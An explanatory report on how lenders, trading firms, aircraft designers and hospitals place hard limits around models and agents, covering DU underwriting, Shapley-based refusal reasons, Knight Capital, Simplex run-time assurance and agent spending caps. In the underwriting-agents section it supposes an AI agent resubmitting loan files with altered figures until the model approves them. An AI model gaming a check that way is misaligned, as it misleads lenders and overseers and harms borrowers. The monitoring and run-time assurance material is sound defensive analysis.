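| Old version | Model approves, rules block | Model approves, rules block |
| New version | Model approves, rules allow | Model refers with caution |

The old rules blocked both loan A and loan D, although the borrower on loan A had a much stronger credit history. The new model accepts A and rejects D. The model approved about 3% to 4% of recent applications despite their failing the conditions that Fannie Mae removed. Fannie Mae replaced a proxy rule only within one range of debt ratios, and it expected the change to make the loans it bought slightly riskier on average. It kept the 50% cap, which still appears in its *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025).

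Fannie Mae has since dropped another rule. In 2017, a credit score below 620 made a loan ineligible regardless of the model's result. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026), DU loans now need no minimum score, while fixed-rate loans that a person underwrites still need 620. The score still affects the price, so an applicant may pass the model's assessment and then pay more because of a score that barely affected that assessment.

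The model can also change more often. In *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending*, Schwartz and Threadgill (2024) explained that DU's version 12.0 would allow up to four updates a year from 2025, compared with one or two before. An update can therefore alter any rule that Fannie Mae has moved into the model.

### How a scorecard gives reasons

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give an applicant the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Telling the applicant only that they failed to achieve a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must come from the part of the system that the applicant failed. If a rule automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy. If a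 score led to the refusal, the reasons must relate to factors used in the score.

A traditional credit score comes from a scorecard, a table that awards points for each fact about an applicant. Lenders usually derive the points from logistic regression and scale them so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment:

```
odds of repayment = 30 × 2^((score − 600) / 20)
```

On this scale, 30 borrowers with a score of 600 repay for each one who defaults, so 3.2% default. At 585, the odds of repayment are 17.8 to 1, so 5.3% default. Suppose Nora's score of 585 comes from the scorecard below and her bank declines anyone under 600.

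| Factor | Nora | Her points | Average for applicants who just pass | Gap | Average for all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 14 months | 80 | 104 | −24 | 106 | −26 |
| Debt ratio | 33.75% | 110 | 114 | −4 | 118 | −8 |
| Missed payments in past year | None | 160 | 136 | +24 | 138 | +22 |
| Length of credit history | 5 years | 120 | 126 | −6 | 151 | −31 |
| Card balances as a share of limits | 60% | 115 | 125 | −10 | 127 | −12 |
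| **Total** | | **585** | **605** | **−20** | **640** | **−55** |

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. The bank can compare Nora with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, and pick the factors where she falls furthest below them. The first method puts her time in the job at the top, followed by her card balances. The second puts her short credit history first and her time in the job second.

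Both notices would be accurate and lawful, but they would not be equally useful to her, because she can pay down a card within months but can only wait for her credit history to lengthen. So the reasons lenders gave for refusal depended on their choice of method long before machine learning.

### Shapley values

A scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, so anyone can see what each one contributed. In most machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. A short time in a job might matter little for someone with low card balances but a lot for someone close to their credit limits.

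A lender can divide the result among the factors using a method the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint project. For a refusal, the lender starts from a baseline applicant, changes one fact at a time to match the refused applicant, and records how much each change moves the score. These amounts depend on the order of the changes, so the method averages them over every possible order.

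Suppose a model uses only two factors, time in the job and card balances, and gives a typical applicant a score of 640. With Nora's time in the job, that applicant would score 630. With Nora's card balances instead, the score would be 620, and with both it would be 585.

| Order of changes | Effect of time in job | Effect of card balances |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | −10 | −45 |
| Balances first | −35 | −20 |
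| Average (Shapley value) | −22.5 | −32.5 |

The two values add up to the full gap of 55 points, and card balances are the main reason. For any number of factors *n*, the value of factor *i* is:

```
value(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ score(S with i) − score(S) ]
```

Here *S* runs through every set of the other factors, |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*, and score(*S*) is the score when the factors in *S* have Nora's values and the rest have the baseline's. With 20 factors there are more than a million sets, so software uses shortcuts.

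Now suppose the bank compares Nora with an applicant who barely passed, scoring 605, with card balances nearly as high as hers. That applicant would score 588 with Nora's time in the job, or 600 with her balances. The Shapley values become −16 for the job and −4 for the balances, so Nora's time in the job becomes the main reason for the refusal, even though the model, her file and the decision are the same.

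When factors are correlated, the lender must also choose how to measure each one's effect on a refusal. It can change one fact and hold the rest fixed, which may produce an unrealistic applicant, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of credit history. Or it can let the other facts shift as they do in real data, but this can attribute part of a refusal to a factor the model never uses, because it is correlated with one the model does use. A lender shouldn't put such a factor in a notice, since Regulation B's commentary limits the reasons to factors in the score.

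Lenders and regulators have disagreed about how far to trust these methods. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) warned in a circular on complex algorithms that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must still be able to validate them. Zest AI, which sells Shapley-based methods to lenders, replies in *Model Explainability Reexplained* (2025) that these methods don't rely on approximations of the model. It has a point, because exact Shapley values are calculated from the model's own scores, which avoids Rudin's objection to explaining one model with a second, simpler one. But the values add up correctly whatever baseline the lender chooses, so a correct total doesn't show that the baseline is sensible.

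FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools on credit models. Its *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reported that some tools could reliably identify factors behind a refusal, but that none was best for every task. A lender should therefore settle on its explanation method and baseline before it sees any refusals, and record both with each decision. It can also check a stated reason by improving that factor in the applicant's file and running the model again. If the score hardly changes, the reason is probably wrong.

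### Which US guidance still stands?

The bureau told lenders in a 2022 circular that using a complex model did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned against ticking the nearest item on the sample refusal form when it doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, if a model marked Nora down for her card balances, the lender would be wrong to tick "insufficient income".

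The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It revoked nearly 70 guidance documents that day, by the count in Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. Liput's (2026) trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 with much the same content as the 2022 circular, but the number may be a mistake for 2022-03.

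The main duty still applies after the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and the regulation. A lender still breaks the law if it refuses people credit using a model it can't explain. But lenders no longer have the bureau's view of what counts as an adequate explanation, including its warning about approximations, so they have less guidance when choosing between two sets of Shapley values.

### Putting a rule inside the model

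A lender can also restrict what a model may learn. Suppose that in a bank's old loans, 2% of borrowers with 20 to 30 years in a job defaulted, but 3% of the few with more than 30 years did. A flexible model might deduct points for more than 30 years in a job, and an applicant could then be refused a loan for staying that long. The bank would find that reason hard to defend in a refusal notice, and the pattern might only reflect chance defaults by a few borrowers.

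A monotonic constraint prevents this. It requires that, with everything else equal, more time in a job never lowers the score:

```
if months_1 < months_2:
    score(months_1, other facts) ≤ score(months_2, other facts)
```

Many credit models consist of decision trees, which repeatedly split borrowers into two groups. To ensure that longer employment never lowers a borrower's score, the training program rejects any split that would score the longer-employed group lower, and it limits later splits so that they can't reverse the order. People choose the direction of the effect, and the data determine its size. The constraint holds for every possible applicant, whereas a test checks only a sample.

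US law imposes a similar restriction through Regulation B, which lets a statistically sound scoring system use age but not treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than the younger age group it favours most. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025), DU uses records of rent payments to "positively supplement" its assessment, so these records can help a borrower but not hurt her. It treats bank-account data the same way.

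A constraint based on a guess can make a model worse. Schwartz and Threadgill found that borrowers with student loans tended to repay better than similar borrowers with the same debt ratio but no student loans. A rule that a larger share of student debt must never help an applicant may seem obvious, but it would have kept the model from learning this. The lender needs to compare the model with and without each constraint, and reconsider any that substantially reduces accuracy unless the law requires it.

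These decisions are easier to make before training. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions with banks, covers the whole process of adopting such models. The accompanying *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) puts model design and data selection first because early choices about algorithms and inputs have consequences later.

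### What does machine learning add?

Machine-learning models usually rank borrowers somewhat better than scorecards. In *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2015), Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight loan datasets and found that several did better than logistic regression, including random forests, which combine many decision trees.

A machine-learning model can rank borrowers by risk only slightly better than logistic regression when both use the same data. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches using data on some nine million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. Logistic regression gave a random defaulter a higher risk than a random borrower who repaid about 85% of the time, and a random forest did so about 86% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. A large lender might still profit from the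 one-point improvement, but a small one could spend more on validating the new model than it gains.

Schwartz and Threadgill, who work for Fannie Mae, reported a 14% relative improvement in ranking between DU's previous version and version 12.0, but didn't name the measure. They credited part of the improvement to newer loan data, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the modelling method.

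Evidence on approvals is more striking but comes from a company with an interest in the result. In 2019, the CFPB published figures from Upstart, an online lender whose machine-learning model also used facts such as education and employment. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and the average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Upstart changed both the data and the method, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

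Studies disagree about who benefits. Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the random forest, and that the new model would widen the spread of interest rates between groups. They attributed this mostly to the model's greater flexibility in relating borrowers' finances to default, rather than to its using other data as a proxy for race. Their data covered only people who had received mortgages. In *Credit Scores: Performance and Equity* (2024), Albanesi and Vamossy compared a machine-learning model with a widely used credit score and found that young, low-income and minority consumers gained, because the model performed better on sparse or poor-quality files.

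One study compared a random forest with a regression for mortgages, and the other compared a new model with a commercial score for consumers in general. A lender can't infer from either study how its own applicants would fare, so it has to compare approvals by group using its own files.

Better data may help more than a better formula. Blattner and Nelson argued in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) that credit scores are less accurate for minority and low-income applicants largely because their credit files contain less information. Records of rent and bank transactions could fill some of that gap, but they are available for few applicants. According to Schwartz and Threadgill, about 7% of recent DU applications had enough bank data to assess cash flow. Among applicants with little or no credit history, about 2% had usable rent records from bank statements, and including rent payments from credit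 reports raised that share to 4.1%.

US lenders now have less legal pressure to look for unequal effects. In early 2025, the CFPB expected them to search for less discriminatory versions of their models, according to LexBlog. At the time, Regulation B recognised the effects test, under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it hurt a protected group without sufficient justification. A final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the test, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Civil rights and community development groups sued over the change in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Deliberately treating applicants differently because of race or sex remains illegal.

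### Language models and agents in underwriting

DU has assessed mortgages automatically for three decades, so PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) overstates the change when it presents AI agents as a break with a long history of human loan decisions. The article describes agents that shorten mortgage applications and handle routine work on existing loans. Agents are a newer addition to the steps around the assessment, such as reading payslips, chasing missing papers and entering figures.

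An agent can do much of this work on a loan that goes through DU without gaining authority over the credit risk, because it can't raise the 50% cap or move the model's threshold. But it can still change the outcome by supplying a wrong income, as with Nora's misread start date. Fannie Mae requires the lender to confirm that the data is accurate, look for contradictory information that DU never received, and depart from DU's recommendation if that information justifies it. If the lender leaves those checks to the same agent, it has no separate check on the agent's mistakes.

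An agent told to get loans approved might also resubmit a file with slightly different figures until DU accepts it. DU can warn a lender about an unusually high number of resubmissions, which may indicate manipulated data. But under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, such warnings don't affect the recommendation, so the lender has to act on them. It would be safer for the lender to block the agent from changing a figure unless it attaches a new document, and to send the file to a person after the third submission.

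Fannie Mae can require a lender to buy back a loan that rests on wrong information, so mistakes can be expensive. In the opinion article *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model*, Chang (2026) warns that AI decisions that vary from run to run weaken the audit trail and increase this risk. The risk is greater for an agent that judges whether an income is stable than for one that copies a figure from a stored payslip. In either case the lender needs its own records, because under the 2021 guide DU archives a file no later than 540 days after its creation, while the mortgage may run for 30 years.

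If a language model refused applicants itself, the lender would still have to tell them the actual principal reasons. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose when AI plays a part in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). For example, an applicant could see that an agent had recorded her monthly income as $400 instead of $4,000, and get the error fixed. If the notice said only "insufficient income", she might think the refusal was correct.

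## How do trading firms and aircraft designers enforce hard limits?

Trading firms and aircraft designers put a simple monitor between a complex controller and the outside world. The controller, which may be a learned model, proposes an order or a movement of the aircraft. The monitor checks only whether the proposal is within a limit, then allows it, blocks it or hands control to a backup. Banks can check a language model's proposals against rules in the same way, but a trading or flight monitor may have only milliseconds to act, and its limits are measurable quantities such as dollars or metres.

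### Limits on a trading order

In the US, brokers with direct access to an exchange must check every order before it reaches the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, imposed this duty through Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010). A broker's controls must stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The duty comes from having access to the market, so it applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network generated the order.

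EU firms that trade by algorithm have similar duties under MiFID II, the main EU law on securities trading. The details are in a technical standard known as RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). It requires:

- price collars, which block orders priced too far from the market
- maximum values and sizes for each order
- a limit on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange
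- a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on
- a kill function that can immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders
- alerts to staff within five seconds of a problem

Suppose a firm's model wants to buy shares that last traded at $50. The firm already holds positions worth $7.2 million and has open orders worth another $1.6 million. It sends an order only if all three of these conditions hold:

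```
price is within 5% of the last trade
shares ≤ 25,000
filled positions + open orders + this order ≤ $10,000,000
```

The model proposes four orders in turn.

| Proposed order | Price collar | Size cap | Credit limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 shares at $50.40 | 0.8% above, pass | Pass | $9.81 million, pass | Sent |
| 200 shares at $504 | 908% above, fail | Not reached | Not reached | Blocked |
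| 200,000 shares at $50.40 | Pass | Fail | Not reached | Blocked |
| 20,000 shares at $50.40 | Pass | Pass | $10.82 million, fail | Blocked |

The firm blocks the fourth order, which is identical to the first, because the first already counts towards the limit even if it is still unfilled. If the firm counted only filled positions, the total would appear to be $8.21 million, and the model could keep sending the same order until the fills were reported. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to count each order as soon as they send it.

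A firm can override these limits in exceptional circumstances, but only if its risk managers verify the blocked order and a designated person authorises it. The limits also don't measure whether the model's strategy is any good, so the model could lose money all day without breaching one.

### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, had several such controls but lacked adequate ones at the last point before orders reached the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail the firm's failure that August, which involved ordinary software, not AI.

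Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders. Its servers still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer order was filled, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-off flag. A technician left the new code off one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

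When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions, and lost more than $460 million.

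Knight had a 9.5% price limit, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, which is when these orders arrived. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any control that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have tripped within about a second. The $2 million limit resembled the "Decorative Check" in the St. Gallen catalogue.

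Staff did watch positions on a separate screen, but it didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent 97 emails about the error to staff who generally didn't read such messages. Knight had no procedures for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair the router while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

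A simple comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router would have exposed the fault:

```
shares executed + shares in open child orders + new child order
    ≤ shares in the parent order
```

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the market access rule.

### Supervising AI that trades

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, now expects firms to make this comparison, partly to stop such loops. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) also covers some firms' use of deep learning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or generative AI to produce trading signals. Conventional software then turns these signals into orders, often with no human involved. When firms set their limits, ESMA wants them to consider the full range of signals these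 models could produce.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 has provisions specific to AI, and the AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk. A model that trades billions of euros in shares may therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties that will apply to a model that scores a person's loan application. Most of the protection comes from limits on the orders the trading model can place.

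Retraining makes those limits harder to set. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining it, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. If nightly retraining increases a model's typical order size by 1% each time, its orders are 64% larger after 50 nights. Limits calibrated to the original model may then block legitimate orders, and staff may respond by loosening the limits.

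ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which are mandatory, from soft blocks, which only warn a trader. Traders must not be able to override a hard block on their own or get round it by splitting an order. The briefing grew out of a review that followed a crash in Nordic share prices in May 2022. In that crash, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader overrode the warnings on the rest, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

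The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that all ten firms it examined had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. Many ran the checks on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit, the kind of control that Knight's router lacked. But some firms had not clearly decided who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand how they worked. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the suppliers to test them in simulation. The review covered algorithms in general, so it provides no separate evidence on how well the limits contain AI.

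### The Simplex architecture

A trading firm can usually block an order and do nothing else, although that is not always safe. Cancelling Knight's open orders would still have left it holding billions of dollars in shares. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its monitor needs a second controller that can take over.

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. In this design, a complex controller flies the aircraft as well as it can, a simpler backup controller can keep it safe, and a decision module switches between them. Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, which checks a system's actions while it operates. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this switch with filters that adjust the complex controller's commands gradually.

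Designers define two sets of states to determine when to switch, where a state means facts such as position and speed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that point on. An aircraft diving steeply at low altitude may still be in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but that state may no longer be recoverable.

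The decision module predicts where the proposed action would lead:

```
x  = current state
u  = action the complex controller proposes
x' = f(x, u), the predicted state after one control interval
R  = set of recoverable states

if x' is in R:  apply u
else:           switch to the backup controller
```

For example, a drone is flying towards a wall. Its learned controller proposes speeding up by 4 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks a proposal every half-second. The backup slows the drone by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs *v*²/10 metres to stop from speed *v*. *R* contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away.

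| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and speed now | 30 m, 12 m/s | 23.5 m, 14 m/s |
| Predicted after half a second | 23.5 m, 14 m/s | 16 m, 16 m/s |
| Distance then needed to stop | 19.6 m | 25.6 m |
| Decision | Accept | Reject and brake |

At the second check the drone is still in a recoverable state. It brakes and stops 3.9 metres from the wall.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the reasoning behind this test. The monitor checks what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the backup then took over. If the system starts in *R*, accepted actions and the backup both keep it there, however badly the complex controller behaves.

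This is useful for neural networks, which are difficult to verify in full. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's "operational authority" instead of making the controller verifiable. In the drone example, engineers have to verify the braking, the prediction and one inequality, but not the network.

### Tests with F-16s

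The original Simplex design needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, which rules out many controllers that work well in practice. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by checking the backup's plan while the system runs. The system can proceed if the new plan passes, and otherwise falls back on the last plan that passed.

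"The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS" proves that its architecture is safe and applies it to two cases, coordinating several robots and preventing collisions among groups of F-16s. The neural networks controlling the F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but no collisions occurred. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, so the guarantee holds for a real F-16 only to the extent that it behaves like the model.

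Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a related system, software that continually predicts whether an automatic pull-up would still clear the ground. If the margin runs out, the software takes control from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. By 2019, the Air Force credited it with saving at least seven pilots. The unpredictable controller in this case is a person, who may have lost consciousness, and the software works without determining why the aircraft is diving.

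### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the backup working as expected. If the drone brakes at only 4 metres per second every second, then at the second check it needs 24.5 metres to stop but has only 23.5. It hits the wall even though the monitor followed its rule exactly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the backup and the decision module must run correctly. Knight's technicians had no tested backup, and their improvised one spread the fault to seven more servers.

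The monitor also needs accurate and timely measurements. At 14 metres per second, a reading that is half a second old overstates the drone's distance from the wall by 7 metres, enough to cause a crash. A neural network that estimates distance from a camera image would create a similar problem. The monitor's arithmetic would still be simple, but its safety would depend on a learned component, just as a bank's age rule depends on whatever read the applicant's date of birth.

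Engineers can allow for these errors by shrinking *R*, commonly by the furthest distance the system could move in one interval. But caution reduces performance. If engineers designed the monitor for the weaker brakes from the start, it would reject the first proposal too. If the brakes then worked normally, the drone would stop 15.6 metres from the wall instead of 3.9. A drone sent to inspect the wall might never get close enough.

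More computation can recover some of that performance. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), current designs either calculate the reachable states during operation, which is slow on small computers, or use a fixed approximation of *R*, which is fast but too conservative. Operators may also be tempted to turn off a monitor that intervenes too often.

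### Learned components in certified aircraft

Conventional aircraft software has to meet detailed requirements that engineers can trace down to the code. A neural network's behaviour comes from training data, so engineers can't trace it this way. A verified monitor is one possible answer, and the standards body ASTM has published a practice for bounding complex aircraft functions with run-time assurance. But neither the European nor the US regulator has finished its general rules for certifying learned components.

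The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by their relationship with people. In a September paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

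EASA published its first proposed specifications in November 2025. They cover levels 1 and 2 and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning and generative AI will come later, according to Unmanned Airspace. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and level 3 systems, including operations with no person present.

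EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should get approval if people rely on the output in a safety-related task without such a check. The more errors the check can catch, the less evidence the organisation needs about the AI.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released its own AI roadmap in July 2024. According to The Air Current, the roadmap sets out seven principles and an incremental approach, and treats AI as a tool rather than a human. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from AI that keeps learning in service. A monitor calibrated for a fixed network may not suit one that changes in service, much as retraining can undermine a trading firm's limits.

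*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, assessed run-time assurance among other methods and concluded that aviation still needs new AI-specific standards and certification processes. A European working group is writing one such standard, ED-324, with US partners. It is due by 31 December 2026, but the group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft.

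### Spending caps and fair refusals

A spending cap suits this design well. Suppose Nora lets an AI agent spend $150 on running gear. The agent has spent $90 and proposes a $70 payment. The monitor adds the two, gets $160 and blocks the payment. The monitor's inputs are all on record, its prediction is simple addition, and its backup is not to pay, which usually does little harm. If two agents share the budget, the monitor must also reserve money for pending payments, as a trading firm does for open orders.

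The fairness of a loan refusal has none of these features. The bank can't measure whether a refusal is fair at the moment it refuses Nora, because fairness depends on how it treats similar applicants and on which differences between them justify a different result. The bank also has no safe backup, because refusing Nora a loan she would repay would harm her, and so would approving one she can't afford.

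A bank could try to set a numerical limit for fairness. Suppose it has approved 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, and its monitor blocks any refusal that would widen the 15-point gap. The next applicant from the second group would get a loan regardless of her finances, while an applicant from the first group with the same finances could be refused. If the groups were defined by race or sex, the bank would be discriminating illegally. The bank can instead compare approvals across groups every month and suspend the model if it finds an unjustified gap, but by then it will have refused some people unfairly.

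Hard gates can still enforce the parts of a lending policy that the system can check before it acts, such as a ban on using an applicant's religion.

Companies that build payment systems for consumer AI agents have adopted spending limits of this kind. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed instructions called mandates. A shopper who won't be present for a purchase can sign one that sets a maximum price and other conditions. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released a protocol the same month that gives the merchant a payment token. The token works only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time.

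In both designs, a system outside the agent checks the limit, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model following an instruction in its prompt. The protocols describe how the limits should work but give no figures on how many unwanted purchases they prevent. A cap also doesn't stop mistaken purchases that fall within it. If Nora's agent orders a $60 pair of shoes in the wrong size, the payment will go through.

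## Who decides in medicine, health insurance and public benefits?

In medicine, clinicians usually make the final decision and software advises them. Some health insurers let software approve treatment but leave refusals to clinicians. In public benefits, legislation determines who qualifies, so a rule engine can settle most cases once it has the right facts. But people with the formal power to decide may accept whatever the software recommends, or ignore its warnings because there are too many.

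### Guideline rules before a language model

Endometrial cancer starts in the lining of the womb. Doctors use guidelines to sort patients into four risk groups, which help determine treatment. Some findings override others. For example, if a tumour has a mutation in a gene called POLE, the patient belongs in the low-risk group even if the tumour looks aggressive under a microscope. A model trained for average accuracy can put these patients in the wrong group, because the mutation is rare and a tumour's appearance usually matters a lot.

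Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EndoGov*, describe a system that applies the guidelines' fixed rules first. AI agents extract facts from tissue images, molecular tests and clinical records, and a rule engine then works down a list. In outline:

```
if POLE mutation:                                   low risk
else if abnormal p53, stage IA, no muscle invasion: high-intermediate risk
else if abnormal p53:                               high risk
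else if stage III or above:                         high risk
else if an aggressive cell type, such as serous:    high risk
else:  use the guideline table, then the language model if still unclear
```

The language model can't change the result of a hard rule. The team tested the system on the archived records of 541 patients, and the hard rules decided 279 of the cases. The table compares the full system with simpler versions. The last column covers only patients to whom a hard rule should have applied.

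| System | Correct risk group | Broke a hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with rules applied to its answer | 52.9% | 0% |
| Rules alone | 80.0% | 0.93% |
| Rules, with a statistical formula for unclear cases | 88.4% | 0% |
| EndoGov with Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | 0.93% |
| EndoGov with Llama 3.3 70B | 88.2% | 0.93% |
| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 94.3% | 0.93% |

Changing the language model did not affect compliance with the hard rules, but it greatly affected performance on the unclear cases. With Qwen, the system did slightly worse than the rules alone. The statistical formula beat Qwen and matched Llama, so a hospital should test a cheap formula before paying for a language model. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do much better without the rules.

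Neither processing time nor cost is an obstacle. Cases that a hard rule settles take milliseconds, and the others take about four seconds and cost half a cent each on average.

Most of the remaining errors came from incorrect facts about the patient. When the records contained direct results for the key molecular markers, EndoGov was right 98.6% of the time. When it had to infer the tumour type from gene activity, that fell to 85.2%. On 95 patients from a second archive, it was right 84.2% of the time and put 14 of the 27 high-risk patients in a lower-risk group. The molecular agent had missed their abnormal p53, so the rule that would have kept them in the high-risk group was not applied. If a hospital had released only the 17 results that came from hard rules and sent the other 78 patients to doctors, it would have caught every error, but the software would have saved little work.

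The rules need checking too. One rule puts tumours at stage II or above in the high-intermediate-risk group if they have faulty DNA repair, and it takes priority over a rule that puts every tumour at stage III or above in the high-risk group. The published priorities would therefore place a stage III tumour with faulty DNA repair in the high-intermediate group. The team's count of the rules that fired omits the DNA-repair rule, so the software apparently didn't run exactly as published. Two researchers had checked the rules against the guidelines, but three cancer specialists had yet to review them formally.

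The records came from real patients, but nobody has used EndoGov to treat a patient. Three specialists looked at 20 of its outputs and rated them favourably. The correct answers for the second archive came from the same guidelines as the rules, so that test measures agreement with the guidelines, not whether patients did better. The guidelines define a patient's risk group, which only estimates whether the cancer will return.

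### Sepsis warnings

No guideline can settle in advance whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, so hospitals want early warnings. These warnings are proxies for sepsis, whether they come from rules or models.

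An older rule, SIRS, raises an alert when at least two of four signs are abnormal: temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. A newer one, qSOFA, does so when a patient has at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Churpek and colleagues (2017) compared them in about 30,000 hospital patients with suspected infections. SIRS flagged 91% of those who later died or went to intensive care, but also 87% of those who did not. qSOFA flagged 54% of the first group and 33% of the second.

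Hundreds of US hospitals use a machine-learning model from Epic, an electronic health records supplier, to predict sepsis. The model's first version did badly in independent tests. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found that it caught only 33% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which trains on each hospital's own data.

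The new version ranked patients much better, but most of its alerts were still false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system.

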